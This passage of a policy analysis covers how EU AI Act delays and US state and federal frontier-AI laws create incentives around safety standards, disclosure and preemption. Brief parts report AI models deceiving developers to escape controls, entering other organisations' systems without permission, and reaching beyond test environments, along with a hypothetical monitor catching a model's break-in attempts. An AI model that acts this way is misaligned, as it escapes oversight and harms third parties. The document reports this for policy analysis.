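The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026 for uses in Annex III, and a year later for products under Annex I. By mid-2025 firms could see that the standards would not be ready. In an open letter that July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it took the companies' concerns "extremely seriously" and would address some of them in a package to simplify EU digital law, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Says It Won’t Delay Implementation of AI Act*.

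The package, the Digital Omnibus, included a delay after all. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on November 19, tied the start of the high-risk duties to whether firms had the tools to comply. Once the Commission decided that adequate support was available, the duties would apply six months later for Annex III uses and 12 months later for Annex I products. Even without that decision, they would apply by December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and by August 2, 2028 for Annex I products.

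This resembled a duty that begins only when a standard exists, which rewards delay. Suppose the high-risk duties cost a provider of hiring software €50,000 a month. If the Commission had confirmed in December 2026 that support was available, the duties would have started in June 2027. Confirmation in June 2027 would have moved the start to December 2027 and saved the provider €300,000. Further delay would have saved nothing because of the final date.

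The proposal also limited the incentive to delay standards, because the Commission could count its own guidance or common specifications as adequate support. A slow committee could not have held back the duties by itself, so a firm that wanted more time would have needed to influence the Commission as well as JTC 21.

Parliament and the member states dropped the link between the start dates and the standards. The final law, adopted on July 8, 2026 and in force since July 27, sets fixed start dates of December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Late standards therefore hurt firms, because they must comply without a presumption of conformity, and biometric firms must also pay an outside assessor. Firms should want standards before the start dates, preferably lenient ones. This incentive is closer to the one in the original argument about early, weak standards, although here a standard removes uncertainty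 and sometimes an outside assessment, rather than a disclosure duty.

A fixed date has this effect only if firms believe it will hold. The original dates were fixed too, and lawmakers moved them partly because standards were late, a reason they gave in the preamble to the new law along with the slow appointment of national authorities. A firm could reasonably expect the same argument to work again in 2027. The law tries to prevent this by calling on the Commission to have support for firms ready in time, but it has no provision for what happens if the Commission fails.

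A delay also benefits firms even after it ends, because a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. For example, a firm that first sells a hiring tool on December 1, 2027 can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements, while a firm that first sells a similar tool on December 2 must meet them all.

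The exemption may not last long for AI products that change often, and providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. But the exemption also discourages firms from making large improvements that could trigger every duty at once. The US crib rule was stricter because child care centres and hotels eventually had to replace their old cribs.

The Omnibus also reduced one disclosure duty without waiting for a standard. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it falls under an Annex III heading, must register the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this requirement. The final law kept it but removed two items from the registration, including the provider's summary of why it considers the system not high-risk. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment. The public will see that a firm claimed the exemption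 but will have less information for disputing the claim.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, a technology vendor's blog, reports that European data protection authorities warned of regulatory backsliding and that civil society groups thought the delay weakened fundamental rights. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for an exemption for machinery, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Negotiators failed to agree in late April 2026 but reached a deal on May 7.

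Machinery makers got most of what Merz had asked for. AI in machines now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add requirements matching the AI Act's to that law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. If they do match, the makers will face one set of rules instead of two, and workers will have similar protection. Until the Commission writes them, it's hard to know whether the exemption only simplified the rules or also weakened them as a concession to the makers.

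### Whether firms wanted early or late standards

Industry's clearest public demand was to delay the duties. The companies that signed the 2025 letter did not ask for a quick, lenient standard that would let them stop reporting. Their demand fits the prediction for cases where duties wait for a standard better than the prediction for cases where a standard replaces them. It is also unsurprising given the Act's structure, because a high-risk provider that follows a harmonised standard still has disclosure duties.

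The demand for more time was at least partly practical. A firm that wants to comply struggles to design a system to meet a requirement such as appropriate accuracy when nobody has defined how to measure it. Lawmakers accepted that the missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Firms that wanted clarity and firms that wanted to avoid the duties would both have asked for more time.

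Little evidence suggests that companies deliberately slowed the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory accused large companies of dominating it, not of delaying it. The delay has other plausible causes, including the Commission's rejection of the international standard, the problems its officials found in the drafts, and the need to write many standards at once for a law finished only in 2024. But some firms on the committee gained from the delay, and without minutes or a list of members' employers, outsiders can't check whether any of those firms contributed to it.

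There is little evidence on whether the standards are weak, because only one relevant standard is finished. That standard, on quality management, passed the Commission's review, and a consumer group supports it. The standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management will be a better test, because their committees must decide how much error or risk is acceptable, and firms have more to gain from vague wording.

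General-purpose models would provide the closest test of the original argument. A standard for these models could end the Code's safety frameworks and model reports, and the models' developers are few and well resourced. The absence of a request for such a standard is some evidence that the developers have not pushed hard for one, or have not succeeded. They may also be content with a voluntary code.

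The high-risk standards will test the new dates sooner. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the record-keeping standard is published on May 30, 2027, as forecast, and the Commission acts as quickly, firms will have about three months to apply it before December 2. If publication slips by half as much as the enquiry did, firms will reach that date without the standard and can ask for another postponement on the same grounds as before.

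## US frontier AI laws: state reporting duties and the federal bills that would replace them

Unlike the duties that the EU postponed before they began, California's reporting duties for frontier developers have applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's will begin in January 2027. Several proposals in Congress would replace these state laws, mostly with federal disclosure duties and audits rather than a safety standard. Developers could therefore gain from the proposals even if nobody ever wrote a standard.

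### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue count as "large" frontier developers and have the most duties. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles ten matters, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.

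The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents also applies to smaller frontier developers, and every developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to report a theft until someone was hurt. Loss of control of a model also counts only if it results in death or injury.

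Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty also applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework. The law therefore makes a developer's safety rules binding but lets the developer write them, so a developer that promises less faces less risk of penalties. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited these weaknesses to argue for a stronger federal law that would let agencies set minimum safety measures and hold companies to them.

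New York at first went further than California. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The state then amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original text with one that closely follows SB 53 and has no rule against releasing a dangerous model.

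New York kept some stricter terms. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Large developers must also file a statement every two years identifying their main owners, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. But New York replaced its central rule, a vague one against unsafe releases, with disclosure duties, which is the reverse of what a replacement clause does.

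The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces SB 53 to Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a 2024 bill to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills turned towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the same Assembly committee. The final law instead requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

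Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start on January 1, 2028, and the fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law otherwise closely tracks the California and New York texts, though it also strengthens internal whistleblower channels and stops local governments from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

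### When a federal rule can stand in for a state report

SB 53 allows a federal rule to replace California's incident-reporting requirements. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," the state's. If a developer tells the office that it will follow the designated document, California treats it as meeting the state requirements to the extent that it follows that document.

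This provision covers only SB 53's section on incident reports, so a developer using it would still have to publish its framework and model reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) calls it a safe harbour and describes it as if it covered the law's standards in general.

Under SB 53, a developer that chooses a federal guidance document and then fails to meet it has broken state law. Federal guidance is usually voluntary, and a firm could otherwise claim credit for guidance it only partly followed. The clause also protects against later weakening of federal standards. If a federal agency extended its reporting deadline from 15 days to 60, the office would have to withdraw its approval. OSHA's 1971 limits, by contrast, stayed in force even as they fell far behind the evidence.

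California could still lose information because the federal document need not require reports to the state, and the state's annual public summary covers only incidents that its own office has reviewed. New York has the same equivalence test but requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them. This requirement adds little burden, and California could adopt it without weakening the incentive to follow a single federal rule.

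No US law appears to end AI reporting outright once a safety standard exists. The California and New York clauses let a developer replace one incident report only with another that is about as demanding. A safety standard without reporting requirements would not meet that test, so a developer gains nothing from a weak standard.

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, comes closer to a replacement clause because it would let another body's requirements count in place of the state's. It would treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as complying with part of the bill if it agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. An agreement with a federal agency could have the same effect. A developer might negotiate an undemanding federal agreement, so the bill's protection would depend heavily on what such an agreement had to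 contain.

The equivalence tests bind state officials but not Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Congress can preempt a strict state duty with a weaker federal one or with none. A developer that wanted relief from state reporting would therefore do better to lobby Congress than to persuade California that a federal rule was equivalent.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

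President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order's main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would work much like SB 53's clause without the equivalence test, since the order did not require it to be as strict as the states' standards. As JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, the order does not itself preempt any state law, so developers should assume that the state duties still apply.

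The proposals in Congress differ most in who would write safety standards and whether state laws would survive.

| Proposal | Who would write safety standards | Reporting and checks on developers | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Commerce Department, voluntary only | Federal reports and licensed private verifiers | Displaces laws aimed at AI development for three years |
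| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce sets minimum requirements for developers' frameworks; verifiers propose their own tests | Federal reports, yearly audits and licensed verifiers | Displaces state duties on disclosure, audits and incidents, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government, binding | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger laws survive |
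| MONITOR Act | Commerce approves each advanced model before release | Private verifiers | Stronger laws survive |

#### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop voluntary standards for AI security, which would not replace any reporting. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish frameworks, and private verifiers licensed by CAISI would check whether the frameworks were adequate.

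California's office might have accepted the draft's incident rules as substantially equivalent under its test, but New York's would have had good reason not to. The draft's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours match California's, but New York allows three days rather than 15. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, would count incidents in which nobody had yet been harmed. The draft would leave out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which the state laws include.

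The draft's preemption would have made those tests irrelevant. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have displaced state laws specifically targeting AI development, which could include all three frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued in a news story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

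The preemption would have expired after three years, while the federal duties would have continued. This sunset clause would have reduced what developers could gain from displacing state law and given Congress a reason to review the results.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and require a yearly review. Developers could no longer satisfy the law with whatever framework they chose to write. But the requirements would apply only to the framework document and would not set a level of risk at which a developer had to hold back a model.

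Very large developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) would also need a licensed private verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer estimates that a model will produce $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the model could pass because the expected damage is $10 billion. The developer would estimate most of the benefits itself.

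Each verifier would propose its own tests when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. Developers could choose among the licensed verifiers, which gives verifiers some reason to be lenient. The bill tries to offset this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and by revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which removes one reason to be careful.

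Developers would still have to report incidents under the FRONTIER Act, and in some respects the duty would be stricter than under California's SB 53. They would have 72 hours to report an incident, including any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if no one was injured. SB 53 does not require developers to report a theft that injures no one. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The bill would also cover developers that spend heavily but have little revenue. A laboratory that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count as large, though its revenue is well below California's threshold.

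Two provisions would allow the duties to cover fewer developers or start later without any new standard. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, and so could use them to exempt developers but not to add any. EPA's 2006 rule on toxic emissions similarly reduced reporting by changing a threshold. Verifiers would start work a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for a client, so each month's delay in licensing would save a very large developer money.

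The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk, but does not define "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kinds of law the bill targets. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. A court could read "new" to cover only laws that states pass later, or to cover any state duty that goes beyond the federal ones. Congress should define the term, because its meaning determines whether California's reports continue.

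If the bill did displace the state laws, there would be a gap before its own requirements took effect. For example, if it became law on January 1, 2027, state duties would lapse at once, but large developers would not have to publish a federal framework until January 1, 2028, and the Commerce Department would have until June 30, 2027 to set up a channel for incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a similar objection, predicting that a private market for verifiers would take years to develop. It also objected that the preemption had no sunset clause. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

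#### The December proposals

In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing after the November elections. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027.

By December Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

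The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that clearly provides for binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government standards and that government staff would test them inside the companies, including before internal use. CAISI could also require developers to keep the growth of model capabilities within stated limits. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the law passed. In the worked example, a firm that must keep reporting after a standard takes effect saves money for every year the standard is delayed, so developers would have reason to ask for more time.

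The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, in effect writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. An approval requirement works like a binding standard even if the criteria are unpublished, but developers and the public would then find decisions harder to dispute.

None of the descriptions of these bills includes a clause that would end reporting once a safety standard was adopted. The main trade developers could seek in Congress has been to accept a federal law in return for relief from state laws.

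### What the companies asked for

Anthropic wrote its own version of that trade. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes its main provisions:

- Outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices, but they could certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standard.
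- To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- Federal law would displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Child safety laws and some others would survive. After the states lost their power to act, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

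In 2025 Anthropic had called disclosure an interim step. The leaked draft would have kept the federal checks in place indefinitely without giving any agency the power to take the next step. Anthropic's argument that testing methods quickly go out of date is a good reason to keep numerical limits out of a statute, but a weaker reason to stop an agency from setting and revising them.

Critics objected to several parts of the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to obtain than they are now. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing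 institute, argued that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. There is also a reasonable case for requiring a court order, because a government could otherwise stop a company's models to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. This could explain the court's role, but it does less to explain why the Commerce Department could not set minimum standards for evaluators.

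Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The leaked text was therefore a negotiating draft, and the company may end up supporting something stronger, but the draft still shows what Anthropic was willing to propose to lawmakers.

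OpenAI has asked for more government involvement, at least in outline. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the company once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed in detail. The blueprint included mandatory assessments of frontier models by private assessors, and liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour.

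The institute mostly questioned whether these measures would work. It said the assessments would mean little unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. With only about five frontier laboratories, it added, the government might do the testing faster and more independently than a new private industry. The blueprint also stated the liability rule only as a principle, and the institute considered the missing details decisive. A company can easily endorse a strict principle while the terms that would bind it remain open. In December, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for standards to keep people in control of AI, according to Hashim and colleagues.

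Organisations that provide or promote audits have their own interests in the outcome. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favours a competitive market of independent verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement on Capitol Releases and warned against trying to write perfect rules and freeze them. Verifiers would gain business from such a law whether or not their tests were strict, just as sellers of encryption software gained from exemptions in states' breach-notice laws. Freedman's warning about frozen rules still has merit, and OSHA's chemical limits illustrate the problem well.

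Safety and consumer groups asked for both disclosure and binding standards. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set enforceable safety standards. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without such standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Under their proposal, developers would still have to report even if the binding standard were weak.

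### Weak standard, no standard or one disclosure rule

An adapted version of the worked example shows why preemption might matter more to developers than the content of a safety standard. Suppose reporting to California costs a developer 4 a year, New York's extra requirements add 1 and Illinois's audits add 2, for a total of 7. The table shows the yearly cost and the ten-year saving under different federal laws.

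| Federal law | Yearly cost | Saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None, so state duties continue | 7 | 0 |
| Voluntary safety standard, state duties continue | 7 | 0 |
| California's duties nationwide, state duties end | 4 | 30 |
| No federal duties, state duties end | 0 | 70 |
| Stricter reporting and audits, state duties end | 9 | −20 |

A developer that cared only about cost would most want Congress to override state laws without replacing them. Its second choice would be a single light disclosure rule. It would oppose the strict federal law unless it expected the states to become stricter. If five more states each added 1 to its annual costs, the total would rise to 12, and the strict federal law would save it 3.

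The existing state laws are so similar that one framework could probably satisfy all three. A developer would therefore save fairly little if a federal copy of SB 53 replaced them. Preemption would be worth much more to the developer as protection from stricter laws that states have not yet passed, such as a ban on releasing certain models.

#### Evidence that firms wanted a weak standard

There is little sign that developers wanted a weak safety standard in order to stop reporting. This is not strong evidence against the argument about replacement clauses, because none of the federal proposals would let developers stop reporting in exchange for meeting a safety standard.

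Part of Anthropic's draft might work like a weak standard. If evaluators can certify themselves and choose their own methods, the least demanding evaluator would in practice set the minimum. But a developer that used a lenient evaluator would still have to be evaluated, so the draft would make the check easier to pass without replacing it.

The FRONTIER Act would have created a better opportunity for this kind of lobbying. A new office would have had 180 days to propose rules, take comments and answer them, and developers could have used that time to press the Under Secretary for undemanding framework requirements. HHS chose its encryption methods in only 60 days because NIST had already written suitable standards. The Under Secretary would have had fewer tested standards to borrow and might have relied on what leading developers already did. The yearly review would at least have given the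 office a regular chance to correct weak initial rules.

#### Evidence that firms wanted no standard

The ban on standard-setting in Anthropic's draft is the clearest evidence. It also fits the worked example, in which a firm that must report whether or not there is a standard does best without one.

Congress had earlier considered displacing state AI laws without replacing them. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a 2025 Senate Commerce Committee plan that would have required states to observe a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation to receive certain broadband funds. Congress did not enact it. The plan shows that some senators wanted no state rules, but it is weaker evidence of what frontier developers wanted.

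By contrast, OpenAI's blueprint proposed assessments before release and liability without a blanket safe harbour. A firm that wanted no standard would be very unlikely to propose these. OpenAI might have been trying to shape rules it considered inevitable, or to burden competitors less able to afford assessments, as in Salop and Scheffman's account. It might also have been concerned about the risks. The blueprint is too general to distinguish between these motives, and a detailed bill from the company would be better evidence.

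#### Evidence that firms wanted one disclosure rule

Most of the evidence on the draft laws fits a single national rule that would replace the states' duties and limit what states could add. Anthropic's draft would displace all three state laws and require outside evaluations nationwide. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors similarly argued in public for uniform standards for transparency, audits and incident reports instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

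Uniform rules benefit everyone. An engineer dealing with a stolen model should not have to compare several states' definitions and deadlines, and the FRONTIER Act would have produced more incident reports than SB 53. But uniform rules do not require preempting stricter state laws. SB 53 already lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, and the December bills would set national rules while leaving stronger state laws in place. A developer that wanted only consistent paperwork could accept that approach, or ask California and New York to extend their equivalence clauses to frameworks.

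Preemption of stricter laws is worth more to a developer that wants to limit its future obligations. Anthropic's promise to revise its preemption language leaves its position unsettled, and OpenAI and Anthropic are only two of the companies the state laws cover. Their response to the revised FRONTIER Act will help show how much they value preemption, because the bill offers federal rules without the protection from state laws that the July version included.

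## NIST, ISO and the White House accord: voluntary AI standards in the United States

US developers can already follow several voluntary AI standards while Congress debates binding rules. The best known come from ISO and from NIST, the federal agency whose encryption guides HHS adopted for health data. The newest is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Following them does not end any disclosure duty, but a later law could reward firms that do so, and lawmakers might decide that the standards make a binding law unnecessary.

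### What NIST and ISO ask a firm to show

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described it as widely adopted in the United States and abroad. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify what a system is for and whom it could hurt), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results).

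Under NIST's framework, which "does not prescribe risk tolerance", a firm should decide how much risk it will tolerate and write that down. Before deploying a system, the firm should show that the remaining risk is within that limit and that the system can fail safely.

Suppose two firms sell chatbots that answer medical questions. One firm tolerates one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, and the other tolerates one per 100. If both test their chatbots, meet their own limits and record the results, both have followed this part of the framework, although the second chatbot may be 1,000 times as dangerous.

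ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it lets a firm obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. The firm must have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and keep the results. It must also compare its precautions with a list in the standard and justify in writing any listed precaution it leaves out.

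An auditor can check that the assessments exist and that staff follow the procedures. But the standard does not set a level of harm at which the firm must withhold a system, and the certificate covers the firm's management, not the safety of a particular model. This helps explain why the European Commission rejected the standard for the AI Act.

### The defences in Texas and Colorado

Two states wrote laws that let firms accused of breaking those laws use these documents as a defence. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans firms from building or deploying AI systems for purposes such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm cannot cure.

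Under Texas law, a firm is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. It is also not liable for a violation it finds through its own testing or through complaints. Texas punishes only intentional conduct, so few firms will probably need the defence.

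Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so its standard changes when NIST updates the profile, unlike OSHA's chemical limits, which stayed fixed. NIST can therefore loosen the Texas defence without any vote in Texas. The Trump administration has already told NIST, in its July 2025 AI action plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

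Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, as passed, required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, loans and housing. A firm accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It could rely on another framework only if that framework was substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements or stricter. Texas has no such test, and California applies it to incident reports.

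The Colorado defence did not remove the duty to report. A firm that discovered its system had discriminated had to tell the attorney general within 90 days, even if it had fully followed both documents. This design lets a firm benefit from following the standard while the state still learns what went wrong. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give itself time to revise the duties, so the defence protected nobody for two years after the governor signed the act.

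### Whether a process standard is the weak early standard

NIST and ISO finished their documents before Colorado and Texas gave firms a legal benefit for following them, so firms had no reporting duty to escape by keeping the documents weak. The argument about replacement clauses therefore gets the motive wrong here, although it correctly predicts that early documents like these would set no limits.

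A simpler explanation for the standards' form is that they have to suit any organisation that uses AI, from a bank to a hospital, and no single limit would suit them all. NIST also received about 400 sets of comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations, and a text that many interests can accept tends to be general. Firms may still have preferred general standards.

Voluntary standards become dangerous when a legislature in a hurry looks for an existing standard to cite, as Congress did for OSHA in 1970. If a law excused frontier developers from reporting once they followed NIST's framework, compliance might cost the largest ones almost nothing, because they already write risk policies and test their models. They would only need to persuade lawmakers to choose that framework, without having to lobby a committee for a cheap standard.

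Process standards are more useful where disclosure duties remain, because they make firms produce records, such as impact assessments and test results, that a regulator can ask to see. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they use national and international standards. Readers can then compare how developers apply the same standard, which they could not do with only the standard or only the disclosure duty.

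### New drafts at NIST and ISO

NIST has tried to speed up the development of private standards by writing the first version itself. Under a pilot that began in 2025, it collects suggestions from anyone, writes a "zero draft" and hands it to a private standards body, which runs its usual process. The first topics were how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems.

The pilot lets outsiders comment before a committee's members have settled on their positions. It may also reduce firms' influence, since others can compare the public draft with the committee's version and see whether it was weakened. But the committee still decides the final wording, and the pilot's topics are methods rather than limits. A standard test would help a later regulator set a limit, but firms could satisfy the test standard itself by reporting any score.

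Several of the federal bills would put NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of frontier AI. In January 2026 the center asked the public how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In February it announced an initiative to support industry-led standards and open technical protocols for agents, and research on their security and how they prove their identity. Developers will therefore have a large part in writing the standards, although no disclosure duty yet depends on them.

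National standards bodies each have one vote in ISO's AI committee, SC 42, and ANSI runs its secretariat. In 2025 the committee published guidance on assessing an AI system's impact and a standard for the organisations that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know. The White House accord also relies on outside auditors but has no such rules for them.

### The four commitments of September 29

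President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

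- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
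- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers.

The accord's part about hacking followed several disclosures by the companies. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures gave the signatories more reason to mention hacking, a small example of reports shaping a standard.

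The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The four layers describe a process, like the NIST and ISO documents, but in far less detail. The most important weakness is that the auditor checks only whether controls operate as the company intended. A company that wants its monitor to catch 60 percent of a model's attempts to break into other systems passes if the monitor catches 62 percent, while a company that aims for 99 percent and achieves 97 fails with a much better monitor. If the results became public, the more ambitious company would look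 worse, which gives every company a reason to aim low.

### The dates of December 3

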